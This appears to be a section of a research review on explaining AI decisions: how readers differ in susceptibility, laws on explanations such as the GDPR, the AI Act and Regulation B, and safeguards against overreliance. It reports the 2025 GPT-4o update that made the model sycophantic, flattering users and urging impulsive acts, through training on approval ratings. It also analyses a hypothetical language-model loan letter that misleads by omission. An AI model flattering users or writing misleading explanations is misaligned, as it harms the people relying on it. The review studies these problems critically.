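Jones and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, were best at resisting the conversational advisers. In the first three experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion with ten subscales. When the researchers pooled the results, the advisers' success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. For example, an adviser that persuaded 42% of participants with an average need for cognition would persuade about 46% of those one standard deviation below average and 38% of those one above.

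This difference is small compared with the effect of feedback that an adviser had been wrong four times in a row, which cut the adviser's success on the last question from 48% to 21%. The statistical support is also modest. After correction for multiple tests, need for cognition still predicted how far people's confidence moved (p = 0.009), but its link with whether they adopted the adviser's answer fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Within single experiments, the questionnaire as a whole predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently.

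Participants who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of those answers. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which people who relied on prior knowledge were much better at spotting wrong answers. Both results can be true, because knowing the answer to a particular question is different from having studied the subject. Also, few of the participants in the conversations were real experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

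### Recruiters who rate their own knowledge of AI

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested whether professionals do better with explanations designed for their own work. They recreated a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants and tested it with 410 human resources managers in Germany. In the vendor's publicity, the top candidate had a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

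The managers first rated their AI literacy by judging statements such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions". They saw the dashboard without explanations, then a randomly chosen version with a list of important features, a counterfactual or the general criteria for the ranking. For each version they answered five factual questions with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after they saw the explanation.

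| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Random guessing would get 1.67 answers right, so nobody understood the dashboards well. Only the list of features improved scores significantly, and only for managers with high AI literacy. The ranking criteria lowered scores in all three groups. Yet managers with medium or high literacy rated the dashboard higher on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness whichever explanation they saw, including the ranking criteria.

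In all three random groups, managers who rated their literacy highest scored lowest on the dashboard without explanations. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. People who think they know how such systems work may be reluctant to answer "you can't tell", even when the dashboard gives too little information for any other answer.

The large gain from 1.98 to 3.35 is probably an overestimate. The other two groups of highly literate managers scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard before they saw any explanation, so this group of about 45 people seems to have started unusually low by chance. Kalff and Simbeck also point out the low starting score. Measured from the average starting score of all three groups, the gain would be about 1.1 correct answers instead of 1.4, which is still substantial. Everyone also saw the plain dashboard first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the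 second score.

### The decision matters as well as the reader

The same person may want different explanations for different decisions. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues (2025) gave 698 people in the United States one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. They each ranked six explanations of the decision. One explanation listed every cause, and the others used a counterfactual or compared the person with someone else or with their own past.

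The complete list came first overall, which is surprising given Miller's finding that people prefer short, contrastive answers. For the refused loan, however, participants preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with someone who got a loan. For a diagnosis of high heart risk, a comparison with a person not at risk did about as well as the complete list. A comparison with the driver's usual journey also did about as well as the list when a driving app predicted a late arrival.

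Individual differences were less clear. People with more education found the complete list more understandable, and younger people more often described themselves as avoiding decisions or depending on others to make them. But most of these links were weak, with standardised coefficients of around 0.1, each explaining roughly 1% of the variation between people. Some differences appeared only in written comments, such as 14 participants disliking any comparison with other people while 17 liked being compared with someone similar.

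Ahn and colleagues used imaginary scenarios and measured what people preferred and felt they understood. This matters because the HR managers' results show that a reader can prefer an explanation that leaves them understanding less.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 50% of one group and 60% of another follow a wrong recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

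n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

and more exact formulas give just under 390. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. By comparison, the age groups in the experiment by Fan and colleagues had between 5 and 84 people, and there were seven participants with a doctorate or professional degree.

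This calculation assumes that each person makes one decision. Asking everyone 40 questions reduces the number of people needed, but 40 answers from one person are less informative than one answer each from 40 people.

Studies with small groups also exaggerate the differences they find. With 50 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. If the true difference is 10 points, any significant result in the right direction will therefore be about 1.9 times the true difference or more. A researcher who tests age, education, sex and several personality traits will probably find an exaggerated difference like this by chance, and it may not appear in the next sample.

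Testing whether an explanation affects one group more than another takes even more people. Suppose explanations raise overreliance by 10 percentage points more among second-language readers than among native speakers. To detect this difference, researchers would need to test both kinds of readers with and without explanations. That makes four groups of about 770 people each, or about 3,100 in total.

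Therefore, none of the subgroup results above is strong on its own, and agreement between studies matters more than any single p-value. The findings on education have the most support. Less educated participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in one experiment and found complete explanations harder to understand in another. The result for older people comes from one experiment and goes against the common assumption that they are easier to mislead.

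### What home-care nurses asked for

Interviews can reveal needs that an experimenter would not think to test. For their work on Explanatory AI, Meske and colleagues interviewed and observed six home-care nursing staff in Germany during their normal shifts. They chose staff with different language backgrounds and qualifications, from assistants and trainees to registered nurses.

Care staff in Germany mostly needed help explaining their own work. They have to document what they do, and auditors may later use these records to check whether a decision was justified. One participant said that untrained colleagues often hesitate to write anything down and would benefit from help with phrasing. Some staff avoided documentation because they feared making mistakes in German. At one workplace, four trainees from India still struggled with the language despite regular lessons, and recently immigrated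 staff were often reluctant to ask questions.

The staff wanted plain language that sounded like advice from a colleague, and several asked for videos, for example on how to apply a bandage. They wanted only the essentials when they were busy but accepted more detail on quiet evening shifts. One participant said that older caregivers often have trouble with technology, which suggests that needs may also differ by age, but this was a remark about colleagues and not a test of their understanding.

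None of the participants asked how an algorithm worked, and Meske and colleagues take this as support for explanations that focus on the task. This is weak evidence, because people rarely ask for something they have never been offered, and a nurse might well want to know why a system ranked one patient as more urgent than another. The care provider's management also selected the participants. Six interviews can establish that these problems exist, but not how common they are or whether a better explanation would solve them.

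### Readers missing from the samples

Recruitment rules exclude some of the readers who may have the most difficulty with explanations. Ahn and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, accepted only people fluent in English, and the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues accepted only native speakers. These rules make sense for experiments that do not study language, but the results do not cover someone who reads a refusal letter in a second language.

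Quality checks can have a similar effect. Ahn and colleagues removed 141 of their 839 respondents for skipping questions or leaving answers at the default setting. Jones and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. Most of those people were probably careless, but some may have struggled to read the text, and they would still receive explanations outside the laboratory.

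The shortage of older participants is easier to correct. Ahn and colleagues devoted one of their three rounds of recruitment to people aged 55 and over, and ended up with 62 participants aged 65 or older. Researchers could also deliberately recruit people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities, but they would have to change the materials, because a long online questionnaire already requires much of the reading ability and concentration that such a study would need to vary. An AI expert interviewed by Meske and colleagues said that a screen reader can read prose to a blind person but cannot easily read out a chart of feature attributions.

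The samples are also culturally narrow. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman examined more than 200 user studies of AI explanations. In most of them, the researchers showed no awareness of cultural differences, did not recruit diverse samples and generalised to populations they had not tested. More than 30 reviews of such studies had also overlooked the reliance on samples mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

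Peters and Carman argue from earlier psychological research that popular kinds of AI explanation probably suit people from individualist cultures better than people from collectivist ones. Their survey of samples does not test this claim, but it shows that researchers often do not know whether their results apply elsewhere. The evidence in this section has the same limitation, since nearly all of it comes from the United States and Germany.

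### Equal ability to understand and act

Popoola and Sheppard call an explanation epistemically fair if it gives all recipients an equal ability to understand, contest and respond to a decision. They distinguish this from epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for harm done to people as knowers, such as when others find them less credible because of the group they belong to. For example, a bank could write letters that every applicant understands equally well and still dismiss some applicants' objections out of prejudice.

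Epistemic fairness can fail even if the attributions are equally accurate for everyone. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which comprehension of complex explanations varied widely with education. Framing can also matter. "Your credit score is insufficient" and "a score 50 points higher would change this decision" may describe the same result, but only the second gives the applicant a target. Two applicants who both understand that advice may still not be equally able to follow it if one has no way to earn more.

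According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing metric measures epistemic fairness. But the part that concerns understanding is not hard to measure, since researchers can ask readers questions with known answers and compare groups' scores, as Kalff and Simbeck did. In their study, managers with low, medium and high AI literacy scored 2.17, 2.20 and 2.04 with the ranking criteria, which is nearly equal only because they all did badly. With the list of features, managers with high AI literacy got 0.87 more correct answers than those with low literacy. If fairness meant only equality, the ranking criteria would count as the fairer explanation, even though every group understood them poorly. It would be better to require a minimum level of understanding in every group first, and then compare groups.

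### Fitting the explanation to the reader

The obvious response to differences among readers is to give them different explanations. A language model can easily translate a letter, shorten it or replace a technical term. Meske and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which interns and junior clinicians benefited from directive guidance, while senior clinicians preferred suggestions. A simpler text may help a trainee nurse who is still learning German understand an instruction instead of guessing.

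But the system first has to know something about the reader, and the available clues are poor. The HR managers who claimed to know most about AI understood the plain dashboard least, so a system that relied on their self-ratings and gave them the most technical version might have chosen badly. Guessing from a name, an age or a dialect is worse, because it applies a stereotype to someone who may not fit it. Even a measured trait predicts little about an individual. In the example above, advisers would persuade 38 of 100 people high in need for cognition and 46 of 100 people low in it, so a system that warned only the second group would miss nearly half of the people who needed a warning. Language models already give some users worse answers because of how they write or describe themselves, and tailoring could make such differences look intentional and helpful.

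Letting readers choose the length, language and level of detail avoids much of this guesswork. Ahn and colleagues recommend such choices, and also suggest letting users correct what a system has inferred about them. But choice has limits. In their experiment, 135 participants justified their rankings by referring to particular features, often ones they already thought important. One wrote that "income matters". If a lender's model used both income and gender, that reader might most like an explanation that mentioned only income. A system that learned from such preferences could fairwash the model without anyone intending it.

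Companies can use knowledge of a reader's weaknesses to protect or exploit that reader. Fan and colleagues propose that systems predict when users are vulnerable and respond with clearer statements of uncertainty or stronger warnings. A dishonest lender could use the same prediction to send impressive citations to customers who rarely check them, and full reasons only to those who are likely to appeal. Each customer would see only their own letter and could not tell that others got a different one. This would be manipulation whether the term is defined as hidden influence or as exploiting a weakness. The program that Li and Yin used to alter attribution scores relied on a general model of how people respond, but a company with years of data on each customer could try to build a separate model for every reader.

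Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts mediate between adaptive systems and the communities that use them, which could catch some bad guesses but would be expensive for routine letters. A cheaper protection is to let the language, length, format and order of detail depend on the reader, while keeping the main reasons, the available ways to change the decision and the instructions for appeal the same for everyone. An auditor could test this by requesting explanations of one decision for several invented readers and comparing the reasons in each. A shorter letter must still omit something, so the lender would need to decide, before it knows who is applying, which reasons every applicant must receive.

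## Deployed systems, court cases and legal rules

The law in many places requires lenders to give certain information, which limits their choice of reasons. There is little public evidence about what companies actually send to people, so it is hard to tell whether such rules work. Most explanations go privately to one reader, and outsiders can rarely run the model to check them. Three well-documented cases involve an omission, an apparently false statement and unintended steering, but none shows a company deliberately choosing an explanation to mislead its reader. Greene and colleagues describe profitable kinds of steering, such as "spam explanations" padded with unnecessary features to attract more advertisers, but these come from their simulations and not from companies' observed behaviour.

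### Notices that explain advertisements

Many social media platforms attach a "Why am I seeing this?" notice to advertisements. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues audited Facebook's version in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They bought advertisements, so they knew whom they had targeted, and compared their targeting with the notices volunteers received. They found the notices often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

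When an advertiser combined several criteria, Facebook's notice to users tended to show only the most common one. If a company targeted people interested in both football and diabetes, the notice would mention football, because more people are interested in it, and leave out diabetes. This omission also gave advertisers a way to steer readers, because they could hide a sensitive criterion by adding a common one. The audit showed that this was possible but didn't establish whether advertisers were doing it. Facebook has since changed its notices, and the EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to disclose the main parameters behind each advertisement.

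### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

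OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main score gives a candid reply 0.8 and an agreeable one 0.6, while the score from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main score has 90% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If each score has half the weight, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

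OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it trusted the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

ChatGPT steered users, though apparently nobody intended it to. Carroll and colleagues had described how training on approval could produce this result. The problem affected ChatGPT's replies in general, not explanations of decisions specifically, but a user who asks why a plan is sensible gets reasons from the same model. OpenAI's account establishes that the model's behaviour changed, but it omits how many people acted on bad advice and so doesn't measure the harm.

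### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute over the explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

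In October 2019, the court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but not how those data had led to her score. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected CK's request to do so, even though the company had disclosed nothing more. CK challenged that refusal in another court, which noticed that the explanation seemed untrue. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

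The CJEU considered two possible faults and left the national court to establish the facts. If Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand a copy. If that profile differed from the result the company had given her, it also had to explain the difference. Neither fault would prove that the company meant to mislead her.

### What the company owed her

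Lawyers had long argued over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result, so that they can express their view and contest the decision.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their personal data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

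The judgment does not settle which counterfactual the company must choose when several are accurate. The bank in the fairwashing example could still choose the counterfactual about income over the one about gender, but it could no longer leave gender out of the explanation. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU summarises the duty as covering both which personal data the company used and how it used them, so a reply that listed only income would break the rule even if everything in it were true.

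The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An operator or bank cannot avoid it just by buying the score from someone else. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU decided in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A lending decision might still fall outside the rule if a loan officer treats the score as one factor among many.

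### Trade secrets and the means to check

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed much fuller disclosure. CK would have received her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have given her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. If someone on that list had the same data as CK but a much better score, she would have known that the stated rule was false.

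The CJEU held that a formula alone cannot satisfy the duty to explain, but it did not require such a list or give CK a general right to test the explanation against other people's scores. Those scores are also personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret.

A company that wants to withhold information as secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and may order full or partial disclosure. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Protecting a secret may limit the information a person receives, but they should still receive some.

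This procedure takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, but it only partly solves the problem of false explanations. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could use the secret material to check that an explanation was true. The CJEU's answer concerned how much of the material to release to the person. Data protection authorities have a separate power to obtain all the information they need, so they could check this themselves, but the judgment does not require them to in every case.

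### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets these conditions:

- An organisation takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and Article 86 excludes only those for critical infrastructure.
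- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone.
- That person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone refused by a loan officer who consulted a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main rule for fully automated refusals.

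Article 86 does not define a "main element". The Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), an Austrian guide to the article, notes that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply. A bank would probably have to mention income if income decided the case, but it is much less clear whether the bank would have to mention that it would have approved a smaller loan.

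The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late, but it did not postpone Article 86. Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026, although the rules for classifying the systems it depends on do not apply yet.

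The amended Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new start date only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. This exemption applies to Article 86 but not to the ban on prohibited practices. If this rule is read literally, a private bank that installs a scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

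### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the official interpretation, lenders must disclose the factors they actually used. The interpretation also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

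| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on output from a listed high-risk system, with significant effects | Credit refusals, automated or not |
| How people get the explanation | By asking | By asking | With the refusal, or by asking after a notice of the right |
| Required content | Procedure and principles actually applied | AI system's role and the decision's main elements | Specific principal reasons |
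| Status in December 2026 | In force | Applies since August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 | In force |

The American rule is stricter about omission, but it still gives lenders some choice. Under the official interpretation, a lender can identify the main reasons by finding the factors on which an applicant's points fall furthest below the average, either for people who only just qualified or for all applicants. In the earlier example of a score based on income and job tenure, income was the main reason with one reference group and tenure with the other. If those were the two groups in the official interpretation, the lender could give either as the main reason and still follow the official method. With only two inputs, the lender would probably report both, but a model with a hundred inputs has many more candidates for the four reported reasons.

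The interpretation also doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can give "length of employment" as a reason, for example, without saying how long would have been enough. American applicants may therefore receive a more reliable list of factors than European applicants, but less help understanding them.

In 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not justify vague reasons by claiming that their algorithms are too complex. The bureau can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and it remains in force in 2026.

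### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some practices outright. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and all of them must be met:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
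3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act's preamble says that significant harm can be financial and need not be intended, and that ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves.

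These bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The Digital Omnibus left the two bans on manipulation and exploitation in place and added prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), first published on February 4, 2025, explain how the Commission interprets Article 5. They are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

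The guidelines state that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. They also give an example close to lending, a system that targets people in serious financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products.

### One misleading loan letter

Suppose a woman in the EU asks her bank for a €5,000 loan at 6% interest. The bank's data show that she is behind on her rent. Its model refuses the request but would have approved €4,000 at the same rate. A language model writes her a letter saying that her income is too low for the loan she requested and that she qualifies for the bank's express loan at 30%. Both statements are true. She borrows €5,000 at 30% for three years and pays about €2,640 in interest. The €4,000 loan would have cost her about €380 in interest over the same period.

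If the refusal was fully automated, the GDPR requires the bank to explain the procedure it actually applied, but only if she asks, and the letter gives her little reason to. The size of the loan was part of that procedure, so a reply that mentioned only her income would be inadequate. If a loan officer made the decision, she might have to rely on Article 86 instead, and its start date is uncertain. Under the American rules, the bank could use a standard phrase from the regulator's sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". She could at least infer from this that a smaller amount was worth trying, but the bank would not have to tell her that €4,000 was enough.

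Article 5(1)(a) is harder to apply. Her lawyer would argue that the letter was deceptive because it made the express loan look like her only choice. The bank would reply that everything in it was true and that offering another product is normal business. She would also have to show that she would have taken the €4,000 loan if she had known about it. If she needed the full €5,000 for rent and a car repair, the omission may not have affected her decision. The extra interest could well be significant harm to someone behind on her rent, though perhaps not to a wealthy borrower.

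Article 5(1)(b) fits better if the system chose the letter because she was in financial trouble. A regulator could test this by submitting applications that differ only in whether the applicant has rent arrears. If only the applicants in arrears were offered the express loan and the others were told about the smaller loan, that would be good evidence of exploitation. The case would be much weaker if everyone received the same letter.

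The earlier letter that hides the role of gender shows a gap in Article 5. It misleads the applicant, but a regulator would have to prove that it changed her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Laws against sex discrimination would be a more direct way to challenge the bank, if she ever found out that it had used her gender.

### Do duties to explain protect people?

BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations, argues for these duties in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that people who cannot see the reasons for a decision can't detect errors or discrimination, and so cannot use their other rights, such as a right to correct mistakes. It also expects the duty to deter companies from using criteria they would not want to disclose. Greene and colleagues make a similar point about a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned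 after discovering it was biased against women. Counterfactual explanations could have exposed the bias if words associated with women had kept appearing in them.

Critics doubt that explanations give people this power. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations may create "an illusion of accountability" while the real reasons go unexamined. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a legal article, reports that scholars also question whether authorities can enforce the right when models are so hard to explain in understandable terms. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people with a grievance usually want someone to act on it, and that an explanation may leave them to fight their own case.

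CK's case supports both sides. Without a right to an explanation, she would probably never have found the contradiction between her good credit standing and the refusal. But more than five years passed between the decision in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and few people would persist that long in a dispute over a contract for €10 a month.

The contradiction was also unusually easy to notice. If the company had told CK that her age and address counted heavily against her, the explanation would have matched the refusal, and she would have had no reason to doubt it, whether or not it was true. In laboratory experiments, readers kept most of their trust when wrong answers came with persuasive explanations. Enforcement that depends on complaints will therefore catch clumsy explanations more often than plausible ones, and companies may learn to write letters that nobody questions.

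The two sides disagree less than they appear to. BEUC accepts that without clear guidelines Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation", and Martens and colleagues accept that explanations can be vital. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. It also wants people who receive an inadequate explanation to have a clear way to complain to the authorities. These changes would help people like CK, who can see that something is wrong. To help the woman with the express loan, an authority would have to check the bank's letters against its model before anyone complained.

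## Tests of safeguards

A lender can make its explanations more trustworthy by committing to a method in advance, using a more faithful language model, or withholding protected attributes from that model. The law can also require the lender to give reasons. Other safeguards are meant to help readers catch mistakes or to stop a bad explanation before anyone reads it. Researchers have tested several of these on people, mostly with modest results, while others are still recommendations.

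### Feedback on correctness

The most direct protection against a bad adviser is to tell people when it was wrong. In the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback more than halved how often an always-wrong adviser talked people out of a correct answer they were sure of.

People mostly trusted the adviser at first and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of its mistakes. A good record increased the influence of one-line hints about as much as that of full conversations. This suggests that feedback taught people how far to trust the source rather than how to find flaws in an argument. Feedback therefore offers little protection against an adviser that is occasionally wrong, or one that is honest at first and deceptive later.

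Feedback is also harder to learn from when an AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every choice whether it had been correct, but narrative explanations still made them follow wrong predictions more often. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so people saw it succeed and fail in no obvious pattern. With better systems, feedback is hard to learn from because failures are rare. A system that is right 85% of the time makes three times as many mistakes as one that is right 95% of the time, but it still has a 52% chance of getting its first four cases right.

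In many settings, people never get feedback on a decision. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default, which could be expensive. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a patient with a high predicted risk has a heart attack, and an applicant usually sees only one refusal and one letter. When feedback does come, it is about the decision, not the explanation. If a borrower defaults, the loan officer learns that the approval was a mistake, but not whether income affected the model's prediction more than debt did.

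### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how they spread from medicine and aviation to AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced them as a remedy for overreliance on AI recommendations that come with explanations.

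The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to choose first and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to replace.

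| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The thinking-first designs reduced overreliance, though people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right, which nearly cancelled the gain on the others. If people behaved the same way with a better AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, thinking first would lower their overall accuracy.

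Participants also found these designs more complex. The less they liked and trusted a system, the better they tended to do when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chose its interface based on customer satisfaction might therefore remove the safeguard.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether everyone benefited equally. Among people high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among people low in need for cognition, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. They conclude that the designs most help people who already enjoy thinking hard, and so could widen the gap between readers. This is plausible but uncertain, because both groups improved significantly on the choice of ingredient alone, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Judging by the standard errors,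 chance could also explain the difference between the gains of 9 and 3 points on the stricter measure.

Later experiments by Jones and colleagues show that committing to an answer first is not enough. All participants answered each question and rated their confidence before they met the adviser, yet many still gave up correct answers. More friction does not always help either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, which applies these designs to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust.

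### Disclaimers and marks of uncertainty

A warning is much cheaper than a redesigned interface. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two other ways of discouraging blind reliance. They gave 400 people two difficult questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans, whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the admission test questions was wrong. One group received ordinary advice, and the other three received one of these changes:

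- a disclaimer under every answer, beginning "Remember to verify this information"
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a probability below about 37% or 61%
- an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left readers to work out the conclusion.

To measure whether people could tell good advice from bad, Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer and calculated

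ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. If they follow 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, the ratio is 1.5. A change that cut these shares to 30% and 15% would raise the ratio to 2, but people would then reject most of the right advice. The shares therefore matter as well as the ratio.

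Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the admission test questions, where people followed more right advice and less wrong advice. The highlighting and the implicit answers tended to make people follow less advice, whether right or wrong. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Across all groups, participants got 36% of the admission test questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it.

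The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it didn't show people which to doubt. It could only have worked by making people check the reasoning, which they can do with a logic question but not when estimating the number of beans in a jar. It was also the only success among three changes tested on two tasks, so it may be a chance result. Even a real effect may not last. Half of the participants finished in under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

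The disclaimer has almost no drawbacks. People took significantly longer to use the implicit answers, and the highlighting made them think less of the advice. The highlighting also marked the wrong kind of uncertainty. A language model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big", a choice that makes no difference to the reader, but assign near certainty to a false date.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which adding information about a predictive model's uncertainty to its prediction improved people's decisions. In the meal experiment, however, stating the AI's confidence made no significant difference when people already had an explanation. Meske and colleagues cite research in which numerical statements of certainty helped people find errors but increased blind trust when added to verbal explanations.

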